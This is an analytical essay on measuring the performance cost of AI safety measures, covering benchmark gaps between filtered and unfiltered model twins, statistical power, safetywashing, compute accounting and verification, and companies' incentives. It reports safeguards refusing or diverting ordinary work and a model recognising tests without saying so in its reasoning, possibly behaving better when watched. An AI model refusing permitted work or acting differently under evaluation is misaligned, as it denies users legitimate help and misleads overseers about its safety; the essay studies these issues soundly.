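On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the filters diverted 20.9 percent of Fable 5's attempts to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 3.7 points lower than Mythos 5 overall. If the filters did not affect the other attempts, the diverted ones scored about 18 points lower than Mythos 5 would have. Yet Opus 4.8 on its own trailed Mythos 5 by only 5.3 points on the whole benchmark. Perhaps the filters caught the tasks where Mythos 5 had its largest lead, or perhaps changing models partway through an attempt lowers the score. Chance could also explain much of the 3.7-point gap. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 each made 445 attempts, and if these were all independent, chance alone would typically move the gap by about 2.3 points.

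The Terminal-Bench 4.0 gap is larger, but that edition has only 66 tasks. paddo argues that the gap is real because the standard error, the typical size of a chance error, is about two points per model. The standard error of the gap between two models is then about 2.8 points, which makes the gap 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Two points per model is also surprisingly small for 66 tasks, since a single attempt at each would give about six. The smaller figure probably reflects many attempts at the same tasks, in which case it is weak evidence of how the twins would compare on other work.

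Anthropic's explanation is better evidence that the gap is real. In a footnote that paddo quotes, the company attributes the gap to tasks where "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". This also suggests that it tested Fable 5.1 with older safeguards, so customers may already be losing less than five points.

None of these gaps includes performance lost to safety training, because the twins have the same parameters and therefore the same training. It is also unclear whether the Mythos models have safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" in one place and "more permissive safeguards" in another. If the second description is right, the table may understate how much the safeguards reduce performance.

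The choice of benchmarks also matters. In ProgramBench, a model must rebuild a program from only its compiled version and documentation. The cybersecurity filters block this whole category of task, so the tax there is probably very high, but Anthropic published a score only for Mythos 5. Other pairs of scores aren't comparable. On a legal benchmark, Mythos 5 scored 16.9 percent and Fable 5 scored 13.3 percent, but they were tested on different sets of tasks.

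Fable is not safer than Mythos in every respect, either. According to the September system card, as quoted by paddo, the fallback makes Fable 5.1 "slightly less aligned" than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the weaker model answers some requests that Mythos would refuse. The filters protect against misuse but reduce another kind of safety, which makes it harder to state the tax at a fixed level of safety.

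Outside testers could not repeat the June comparison because Anthropic had not released Mythos 5 to the public. Some tried splitting Fable 5's own results instead. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks, *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports a pass rate of 22.8 percent where Fable 5 did all the work and 17.6 percent where the safeguards diverted work to Opus 4.8. The two groups contain different tasks, so the 5.2-point difference does not measure the tax. Testers would also need to know how Fable 5 would have done on the diverted tasks, which the safeguards prevent them from observing. The published figures are also hard to reconcile. The overall pass rate of 22.0 percent implies that about 15 percent of tasks were diverted, but the evaluators put the refusal rate at about 35 percent.

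Outsiders may now be able to run a better test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the newest twins still share the same underlying model, and Anthropic invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos. If the terms allow it, an accepted laboratory could run both twins on the same questions and publish the results without relying on Anthropic's scores.

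### Helpful-only models

A helpful-only model is the natural baseline for the safety training that Fable and Mythos share. Anthropic does produce such versions. According to the September system card, it also engages outside evaluators who may test a model with harmlessness training, without it, or both. So some outsiders may already have used both halves of the pair that would best reveal the tax. (What evaluators with privileged access can establish is a separate matter.)

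However, the helpful-only results in Anthropic's summaries come from tests of dangerous abilities. For Opus 5, Anthropic tested whether a model could run a covert political or social influence campaign. The helpful-only version fell well short of running one on its own, and the released version refused to try. If a tester scored the refusals as zero, any gap between the versions would reflect the intended effect of safety training and would not measure lost ability. On a similar test, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range of one of the company's warning thresholds. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy and used simulated people as its targets.

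Government evaluators have also concentrated on danger. The UK AI Security Institute contributed two sets of cybersecurity tests to the June system card. One tested the model's abilities, and the other tested how well its safeguards resist attack. Neither was designed to measure how much those safeguards hinder ordinary work.

To measure the tax, evaluators would run the helpful-only and released versions on work that neither has any reason to refuse, such as mathematics, programming and long research projects. But if the developer branched off the helpful-only version early, that version may have missed later training unrelated to safety, and the performance gap between the two would then understate the tax. To avoid this, a frontier developer would have to give both versions equal amounts of training, as in the small Qwen3 experiment in *Who Pays More for Safety?*. The comparison would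 still not measure effects that both versions share, such as those of removing dangerous material from the pretraining data.

### How many questions it takes to see a small tax

Suppose an outsider does get hold of both versions, and the helpful-only model scores 74 percent and the released model 72 percent. If each answered its own random sample of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the two-point gap is

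$$\sqrt{\frac{0.74\times0.26}{1000}+\frac{0.72\times0.28}{1000}}\approx 0.020$$

or about two points. The gap is one standard error, which chance produces easily, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a gain of about two points to a loss of about six. The experiment has shown nothing.

Now suppose both models answer the same 1,000 questions. They agree on 900, either both right or both wrong, and these tell the outsider nothing about which is better. Of the other 100, the helpful-only model gets 60 right and the released model 40. The gap is still two points, but its standard error is now

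$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10-0.02^2}{1000}}\approx 0.010$$

or about one point. The gap is two standard errors, which is borderline. The usual approximation puts the probability of a split at least this uneven, if the models were equally good, at just under 5 percent, while an exact calculation puts it at just under 6.

A smaller tax takes far more questions. With the same 10 percent rate of disagreement, an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point tax requires

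$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times0.10}{0.01^2}\approx 7{,}800$$

questions. Here 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real tax at 80 percent. The general formula comes from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller, who works at Anthropic, gives an example with slightly more variation, in which detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. He suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000.

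Most tests in this debate are much shorter. The same formula gives the smallest tax each test could reliably detect if the two versions disagreed on 10 percent of questions and attempted each question once.

| Test | Questions or tasks | Smallest detectable tax, in points |
|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 30 | 16 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 6 |
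| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 4 |

Repeated attempts help because a model's answer to the same question often varies. In another of Miller's examples, taking ten answers instead of one to each of 198 questions cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this variation is usually larger than the variation from the choice of questions, so researchers could detect differences several times smaller by averaging it away. But repeating 66 tasks doesn't make them representative of all the work a customer might want done.

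Published error bars are often too narrow, partly because related questions don't provide independent evidence. DROP, one of the reading tests on which OpenAI's InstructGPT lost ground, asks many questions about each passage. When Miller allowed for this with Anthropic models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing, who found that typical testing software reports standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small, which would make the true errors roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as reported.

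An easy safeguard is to test a model against itself. Both runs have the same safety measures, so any gap between their scores shows how much noise the method produces. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, reports that scores from two runs of one model can be further apart than the published scores of rival models.

A company that claims a zero tax needs a stricter test, because a small experiment will usually miss a small tax. The company should state in advance the largest loss it would count as negligible, then show that the confidence interval lies within that limit. With a limit of one point and the same rate of disagreement, this takes about 8,600 questions, even if the true tax is zero.

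Outsiders can't do the paired calculation from a system card that gives only average scores. They need to know which questions each version got right, or at least the standard errors and the correlation between the two sets of scores, which Miller recommends publishing. A developer could publish question-by-question results without releasing the helpful-only model or revealing private test questions. If outsiders trust these results, having them would halve the error in the example above.

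### Errors that need no dishonesty

More questions don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Even honest testers face this problem, and companies can also distort their results deliberately.

The apparent tax can depend heavily on whether refusals count as wrong answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, an independent testing company, scored Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond in two ways. The score was 93.2 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.6 percent when every refusal counted as a failure. Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5 is 94.1 percent, so the apparent tax is either about one point or about 39. Both scores reflect what some customers get. Anthropic's apps switch to Opus 4.8 automatically, but programmers who connect to the model directly get a refusal unless they have enabled the fallback.

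An easy test also partly explains the one-point figure. Anthropic considers GPQA Diamond saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that it can barely distinguish them, and plans to stop reporting it. Opus 4.8 supplied more than a third of the combined system's correct answers, yet the total score barely fell. The same filters could lower scores much more on harder science questions, where the two models differ more.

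Questions that have leaked into the training data hide a tax in a similar way. Both models in a matched pair may have memorized the answers, so both score well even if one has become worse at working them out. New questions avoid this problem, but there are never many of them. For one mathematics test, Anthropic chose 71 recent research problems to avoid overlap with the training data, and for another it used the six problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Private questions would also help, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its private questions on Fable 5 because Anthropic kept users' prompts for 30 days.

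Weak elicitation can make the tax look larger or smaller. Anthropic changed its harness for Terminal-Bench 2.1 after finding that the old one timed out 2.7 times as often at one setting. If safety training makes a model pause to check its work, frequent timeouts will lower its score even if it is just as capable, making the tax look too large. A tester could also make the tax look too small by spending weeks tuning prompts for the released model and then reusing them for the helpful-only one.

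Models sometimes recognise that they are taking a test. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did so at significant rates and did not always mention it in its written reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a safety test, its score overstates its safety, and the tax for reaching a given level of real safety is higher than it looks.

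Tests made up of short questions don't capture losses that build up over long tasks. A filter that wrongly intervenes at one step in 200 would rarely spoil a one-step question, but it would interrupt about 39 percent of 100-step tasks. The figures for Fable 5 loosely fit this pattern. The testing firm Artificial Analysis saw the model fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8 percent of tasks in its general index, compared with 21 percent of attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and refusals on about 35 percent of tasks in Agents' Last Exam. These tests also differ in subject matter, so task length can't explain all of the difference.

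Long tasks are also expensive to run. FrontierSWE has only 17 problems and allows 20 hours for each. Outsiders therefore have the fewest results to compare on the work most relevant to a slowdown.

### When a safety score is really an ability score

Stating the tax at a fixed level of safety also requires a sound measure of safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) showed in *Safetywashing* that many safety benchmarks of the time largely measured general ability. They combined 12 ability tests into one score for each of 26 chat models, then checked how closely the ranking by ability correlated with the ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent would mean identical rankings.

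| Safety benchmark | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising moral considerations) | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench (conversations that people prefer) | 78.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI (harmful conduct in text games) | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy (repeating the user's preferred answer) | −66.8% |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing when a company, knowingly or not, presents a gain in ability as a gain in safety. With a benchmark like ETHICS, a company could train a larger model, see its ability and ETHICS scores both rise, and report a negative tax without having done any safety work. The sycophancy test has the opposite bias, since more capable models did worse on it. A company could put real effort into making a more capable model safe and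 still see its score fall, as if the effort had achieved nothing.

Part of the correlation might arise because developers who spend more on ability also spend more on safety. That can't explain all of it, since TruthfulQA had a correlation of 69.7 percent even among models that had not yet had chat training.

These results compare different models, but a benchmark that misleads in such comparisons can still be useful for comparing versions of a single model. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which measures whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Across models the score mostly tracks accuracy, but it may isolate changes in confidence when researchers try several methods on one model. This is another reason to compare matched pairs. TruthfulQA scores improved in all five RealSafe-R1 models while most of their other scores fell, so a general gain in ability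 can't explain the improvement.

Ren and colleagues tentatively suggested that tests of a model's behavioural tendencies may be less prone to the problem than tests of its knowledge of ethics. Anthropic now relies heavily on behavioural tests. For the June system card, AI investigators probed each model in about 2,880 simulated situations, looking for deception, cooperation with misuse and similar conduct. In September, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on this kind of audit than Opus 5, a less capable model, but better than the older Mythos 5. Audit scores evidently don't just rise with ability, though three models from one company are too few to estimate a correlation. A model that recognises the audit as a test may also behave better than it would in real use.

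## Can compute accounting reveal the tax?

Auditors could use computing records to estimate part of the alignment tax, but they would first have to decide which computing counts as safety work. Benchmark comparisons need a second version of the model, but this approach doesn't, because the auditor adds up the computing the developer used for safety rather than measuring how much performance the model lost. Outsiders might also be able to check the total, because the work runs on physical chips that draw power and send data over cables.

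An auditor could separately track the compute used for safety training, the compute used to run safeguards around the finished model, and the share of a company's research compute that goes to safety.

### What the published figures cover

The clearest compute figures for safety training are from OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper. Training the largest version to imitate worked examples took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and reinforcement learning took 60. (A petaflop/s-day is one day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second.) Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so alignment added about 1.8 percent.

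Leike guessed that the same model's development tax was 5 to 20 percent of the cost of developing GPT-3. That range and the 1.8 percent have different denominators, but the gap between them suggests that most of the cost he had in mind was people's time and data, which compute accounting leaves out. The 1.8 percent also comes from an older model. Developers now use far more computing for reinforcement learning, much of it to teach mathematics and programming, so the ratio for a current model could be very different.

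Anthropic has published figures for two generations of one safeguard, its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained on written rules about permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that the first version added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. About a year later, Anthropic reported that the next version added about 1 percent to computing and refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic.

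Much of the saving came from checking in two steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thorough filter uses a quarter as much computing as the model. Running it on everything adds 25 percent to the computing bill. If a light filter that adds 0.5 percent checks everything first and passes only the most suspicious 2 percent to the thorough filter, the two together add 0.5 + 0.02 × 25, or 1 percent.

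A filter that takes little compute to run can still make a model much less useful. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 blocked the whole category of work in ProgramBench, and that loss wouldn't appear in any record of compute use. The record could even show a decrease, because when the filters pass a request from Fable to the older and weaker Opus 4.8, the answer probably takes less compute than Fable would have used.

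OpenAI calls another running cost the "monitorability tax". A monitor can read a reasoning model's written working for signs of deception or other misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. A developer can therefore often choose between a large model that reasons briefly and a smaller one that reasons at length, which has similar ability and more readable working. The smaller model needs more computing in total to reach the same ability, and this extra computing is the monitorability tax. Its size depends on which models and levels of reasoning effort the developer compares, so an auditor couldn't apply one percentage to every product.

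The comparison requires results for several models at several levels of effort, which spending records don't contain. If a company quietly chose the larger model and saved the money, its accounts would show no monitorability tax.

The best-known figure for research computing comes from OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give alignment research 20 percent of the computing it had secured by then. The pledge does not show how much computing alignment research received.

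### The price of leaving knowledge out

Developers can also make a model safer by keeping hazardous knowledge out of it during pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. Running the filter added less than 1 percent to training compute.

Filtering may also make the model learn other subjects more slowly, because filters remove some harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) measures this kind of side effect for a method that steers biology knowledge into a small set of parameters during training and then deletes those parameters. The paper reports the damage to everything else as a compute penalty, meaning the extra training a model needs before it predicts the remaining text as well as an ordinary model does. For a small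 model trained on Wikipedia, the penalty was a few percent.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) measured the benefit in compute too. They removed medical text from the training data, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material. Their largest models then did about as well on medical text as if they had trained with 7,000 times less compute. A developer using this unit could report that a measure adds a few percent to the compute needed for general training and cuts effective compute on the dangerous subject several thousandfold. No single experiment here supports both figures, which come from different methods and models. But such a report would be much more informative than a benchmark gap without a safety level.

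### Turning points into computing and months

The same conversion works for any loss of performance. Suppose that doubling the training computing adds 3 points to a model's score, and that a safety measure costs 1 point. The developer then needs a third of a doubling to win the point back:

$$2^{1/3}\approx 1.26$$

That is 26 percent more computing, which is the compute-equivalent tax. More generally, if doubling the computing adds *D* points and the safety measure removes *T* points, the developer needs 2^(*T*/*D*) times as much computing.

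To convert this into time, an auditor needs to know how fast effective compute is growing. Effective compute is the amount of computing adjusted for better methods, so a company that learns to train twice as efficiently doubles its effective compute with the same chips. If effective compute doubles every six months, a third of a doubling takes two months. The table gives results for other growth rates, using invented numbers.

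| Points added by a doubling | Extra computing to recover 1 point | Delay if compute doubles every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 2 months | 1 month | 2 weeks |
| 3 | 26% | 4 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| 1 | 100% | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |

When progress speeds up, a fixed performance tax amounts to a shorter delay. If the doubling time halves, the delay from the 1-point loss falls from two months to one, while the compute-equivalent tax stays at 26 percent.

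By contrast, a fixed delay loses a company more ability when effective compute grows faster. In this example, a company that waits six weeks (the length of the delay Anthropic has announced) gives up about 0.7 points when effective compute doubles every six months and about 1.4 when it doubles every three. So a company can truthfully say that its safety training sets it back by less time than it used to and that its pauses lose it more ability than they used to, but a critic who hears only one of these statements will get the wrong idea.

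*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post, gives a real example of the conversion. It uses a graph in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, plotted the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of general capability. Two unnamed internal models each shared a date with a public one and differed from it by 1.6 or 1.7 points. The index was rising 29 points a year, so each gap equals about three weeks of progress. dprkay assumes that each pair is two stages of the same pretrained model. The graph gives no evidence that safety work caused the gaps.

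### Why the exchange rate moves

In the invented example, each point always corresponds to the same amount of compute. In practice, the amount per point varies with the total compute used, the test and the period, by enough to change the conclusion.

*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the start-up Magic, reports how well the company's programming models predict text they have not seen, in bits per byte, where lower is better. On private computer code, increasing training from roughly 10²² operations to 10²³ lowered this figure from 0.222 to 0.202. The next roughly tenfold increase lowered it only to 0.194. Suppose a safety measure makes the figure worse by 0.004. If we draw straight lines between the published points, with compute on a logarithmic scale, a developer on the first stretch could recover the loss with about 58 percent more computing. On the second stretch, the developer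 would have to more than triple its computing, even though the safety measure hasn't changed.

The choice of test matters as much. Magic calculates how much more computing its rivals used than its own method would need to reach the same result. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the multiple is 48 on private code and 127 on mathematics. For Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, it is 47 on the same code but 15 on the mathematics. Magic has an obvious interest in large multiples. A compute-equivalent tax would also vary with the test, so a company could report it on whichever subject made it look smallest.

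Small experiments may also give the wrong rate for large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements in training help more with more compute. In an example with made-up numbers, a technique improves efficiency by 1.1 times at 10²⁰ operations and by 4 times at 10²⁵. The penalty from a safety measure could likewise grow or shrink with scale. If so, an outsider who measures a 5 percent penalty on a small open model would have little idea of the penalty on a frontier model.

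Safety filtering can also make models harder to compare, because it changes their training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 in small experiments. Because the models had learned from different data, they could not use prediction scores on one fixed dataset, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks and accepted more noise.

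Patel and Han found that over six years, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better models improved it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold, doubling roughly every 13 months. A frontier company also buys more chips, so the six-month doubling in the earlier example may not be too fast. But an auditor has to say whether the rate includes those chips, because leaving them out lowers the rate and makes the same tax look like a longer delay.

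The measured speed of progress also differs between tests. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI examined four measures of progress. Three sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, while the fourth, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems, continued along a straight line. An auditor who converts a loss into months therefore needs the rate of progress for the ability that was lost, and for some abilities nobody has a good estimate of that rate.

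### Checking how much computing took place

Everything so far takes the developer's computing records as given. To check them, an outsider can start with the number of chips:

$$C = N \times P \times u \times t$$

Here *C* is the total number of operations, *N* the number of chips, *P* the most operations each chip can do per second, *u* the fraction of that maximum the developer achieves, and *t* the time in seconds. If a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, and each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total is about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

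Outsiders can estimate some of these numbers without permission. Sales records and satellite photographs show roughly how many chips a site holds, and the power supply limits how many it can run. Utilisation is harder to estimate. If it could be anywhere from 30 to 50 percent, the total could range from 2.3 to 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations. That may be precise enough to tell whether a company has trained a giant model. But InstructGPT's alignment training used only 1.8 percent as much compute as pretraining, which is too little to detect when the estimate could be off by 25 percent in either direction.

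Power measurements inside the building would narrow the range, since busy chips draw more than idle ones, but they couldn't distinguish training a model to refuse requests from training it in chemistry. Network traffic is more informative because chips that train a large model together exchange updates constantly, while chips that answer separate requests usually have less to send one another. An inspector may therefore be able to tell training from ordinary use.

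The most developed proposals go further and check the computation itself. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one design for two parties that don't trust each other, a "prover" who owns the data centre and a "verifier" who inspects it. Taps on the network cables record what passes between the machines. The prover keeps the readable records and gives the verifier only digital commitments to them, which hide the contents but would expose any later change. The verifier picks records at random. The prover feeds those into a sealed environment, which repeats the computation, compares the results and releases only a report in a format both sides agreed in advance. Physical monitoring guards against unrecorded machines and tampering.

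Random checks catch large deceptions much more reliably than small ones. If a prover has falsified 1 percent of the records, and the check always recognises a false one, 300 random checks will find at least one with a probability of

$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 95\%$$

If only 0.1 percent are false, the probability falls to about 26 percent. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* therefore aims to make evasion either very likely to be caught or too small to matter. But an amount of computing that is too small to matter for a limit on giant training runs may still be large for the tax. By hiding that amount, a company could change its reported safety spending by half.

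Cryptography may eventually make the sealed environment unnecessary. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explains that one party can run agreed code on private data and prove to another that the result is right without showing the data. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note that recent policy studies consider zero-knowledge proofs, one such technique, promising but so far impractical for training frontier models. For now, legal thresholds based on training compute depend on companies' own reports.

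A model's answers to requests are probably easier to check than its training, because each answer is a fairly small computation that an inspector can repeat. If so, inspectors may be able to verify the compute used to run safeguards before they can verify the compute used for safety training.

The field of AI verification grew in 2026 from a very small base. About 40 people had attended an earlier workshop billed as the first of its kind, according to nacicankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. In May 2026, over 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop run by two safety organisations, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). They discussed ways to check AI systems without unrestricted access to them, including zero-knowledge proofs, repeated computation and analogue sensors. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the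 US & China to pace AI development* argues for many competing designs and for a red team of licensed attackers that would control its own test plan and publish its results, even bad ones.

*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concluded on 1 December that none of the new tools was ready to deploy. David, a LessWrong contributor, disclaims expertise and used AI heavily to research the survey. He expects that a treaty to pause training today would mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that the new tools would let the data centres reopen.

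Network taps and sealed environments also have to be installed inside the developer's buildings. Before an agreement, outsiders the developer hasn't invited in can only estimate compute from chips and power, and those estimates are much too coarse to measure the tax.

### Deciding what counts as safety

Even if compute accounting showed an auditor exactly which programs had run, on which data and for how long, the auditor would still have to label each run "safety" or "capability", and often both labels fit.

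InstructGPT's reinforcement learning made the model less likely to write offensive text but also much more useful to customers, so it is unclear whether all 60 petaflop/s-days of that training should count toward the alignment tax. Some of the compute went to pretraining text that OpenAI mixed in to keep the model from losing ability. This text didn't make the model safer by itself, but OpenAI wouldn't have needed it without the alignment training, so an accountant could reasonably count that compute toward either safety or capability.

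Research computing is harder to classify. Suppose a company devotes 2 percent of it to training models to refuse dangerous requests, 10 percent to human feedback that makes models both safer and more helpful, 3 percent to studying models' internal workings, and 5 percent to tests that look for dangerous abilities but also guide product development. An auditor who counts only the refusal training will report 2 percent, while one who counts everything that contributes to safety will report 20 percent. Even perfect records wouldn't resolve the difference, because the auditors disagree about what to count as safety work.

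Verified records do leave less to dispute. An inspector who can read a dataset of a thousand dangerous questions with refusals as answers can tell that it is there for safety. A company could also label each run before starting it, under published rules, and let an auditor check a random sample of the labels. That would stop the company from reclassifying old work. But the labels would not show which experiments the company would have run anyway for commercial reasons, and those are not part of the tax.

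The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists four ways to check on developers: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware that attests to its own use, and protection for whistleblowers. The software and hardware checks can establish what ran, but an auditor has to read the plans and talk to the staff to learn why. OpenAI's description of what its outside assessors may receive, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), includes source code, training data and discussions with researchers, but it doesn't mention records of how the company divides its computing.

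High spending on safety doesn't always mean a high tax, either. A company could give a fifth of its research computing to safety and recover much of the money through better products. Another could spend almost nothing on a crude filter that drives its customers away. An auditor who had only the computing accounts would wrongly conclude that the first company's tax was higher.

### Reading pace from OpenAI's published losses

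Outsiders learned something important in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He proposed pretraining loss as a basis for shared safety standards. He acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but judged that the urgency of shared standards mattered more.

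Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the tester takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, then averages the results. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39.

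METR analysed the figures within two days. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models, all measured on the same unseen sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the probability given to a typical correct token rose by about 2 percent a year before the change and about 17 percent a year after it. The multiple depends on how one draws the lines. A Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

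Nobody outside OpenAI could have made this calculation a week earlier. It is about as good an example as exists of outsiders learning how fast a company is moving from voluntary disclosure, without any agreement. But the data don't show what caused the steep stretch. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep stretch is mostly catching up. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which OpenAI's chart omits. Without the compute data, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

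There are doubts about the measurements too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that the chart may not correct for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens, and that OpenAI admits the sample is small. (Magic's bits per byte avoid the first problem, since a byte is the same size for every model.)

The tax is the difference between what a company did and what it would have done without its safety measures, so its pace alone doesn't reveal the tax. OpenAI published only what it did. If gw is right, failed training runs caused the flat years before 2026, but the chart would look the same if OpenAI had been holding back out of caution. A company could claim credit for restraint during such a period, and nobody could refute the claim from the losses alone.

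The measure is also taken too early in a model's development to register most safety work, which follows pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. If later training can add 22 points without changing the loss, safety training could remove some without changing it either. Techkoll adds that the losses changed sharply in early 2026 but two indexes of capability did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use longer answers.

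On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in reply, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but stressed that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica reports from Anthropic's post that if companies limited only pretraining loss, they would have a reason to push harder on reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems.

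Data filtering is the main safety measure whose cost could appear in such a curve, because it is applied before pretraining ends. To reveal the cost, a developer would have to train a second model on the unfiltered data and publish both models' losses on the same harmless text. Neither company's curve includes a line for such a second model.

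## Who would misstate the tax, and could they be caught?

A company may want to understate its alignment tax to customers and overstate it to regulators. Customers may buy from someone else if they hear that safety makes a model much worse, while a regulator who hears this may relax a rule or impose it on every competitor.

### Who gains from which error

The table pairs each motive with a public statement that might reveal it. None of the statements includes a figure, so they show only which way the speaker leans.

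| Who | Figure that would help | Statement to test it on | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company resisting a rule | High | Carmakers told US regulators in 1973 that they could not meet the 1975 exhaust limits in time | Yes |
| A company that wants its rivals bound too | High, for acting alone | Amodei wrote that coordination would buy time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage" | Yes |
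| A company selling a safe and capable model | Low | In the same essay, he wrote that Anthropic set out to show that careful building can succeed commercially | Yes |
| An opponent of new rules | Low | David Sacks dared AI companies to slow down without waiting for the government | Loosely |
| A company behind in the race | High, to justify a pause | Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX welcomed Amodei's proposal | Doubtful |
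| A state that wants its rival to slow down | Low | No clear example | Untested |

The carmakers and Sacks both opposed regulation, but the carmakers said the cost was too high to bear, while Sacks's dare makes sense only if a company can bear the cost of slowing down alone. So we can't predict whether someone will overstate or understate a rule's cost just from knowing that they oppose it.

Amodei's two statements are consistent. Ordinary safety work may lose a company few customers, while a long delay that its rivals don't match could lose it the lead. Anthropic relied on the second argument in February 2026, when it dropped a commitment to pause on its own. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that the company's stated reason was that less careful developers would otherwise take the lead. To catch a company in a false statement, outsiders first have to establish whether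 it means the performance tax or the time tax.

The motive of the company behind is the hardest to find in practice. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that Anthropic is winning the race and that every part of its plan benefits Anthropic. OpenAI's support fits the expected pattern, since Karpf describes it as losing to Anthropic, but the company in front made the proposal. A leader may like a rule that keeps it ahead. Trent adds that audits and reporting duties are easier for a company with many staff and lawyers, so a leader might honestly report a low tax for itself and say nothing about the tax for a start-up.

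A motive is not proof of a lie, and Karpf himself thinks that Amodei's concern is genuine.

### When can outsiders believe a claim?

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still convey information, but only imprecisely.

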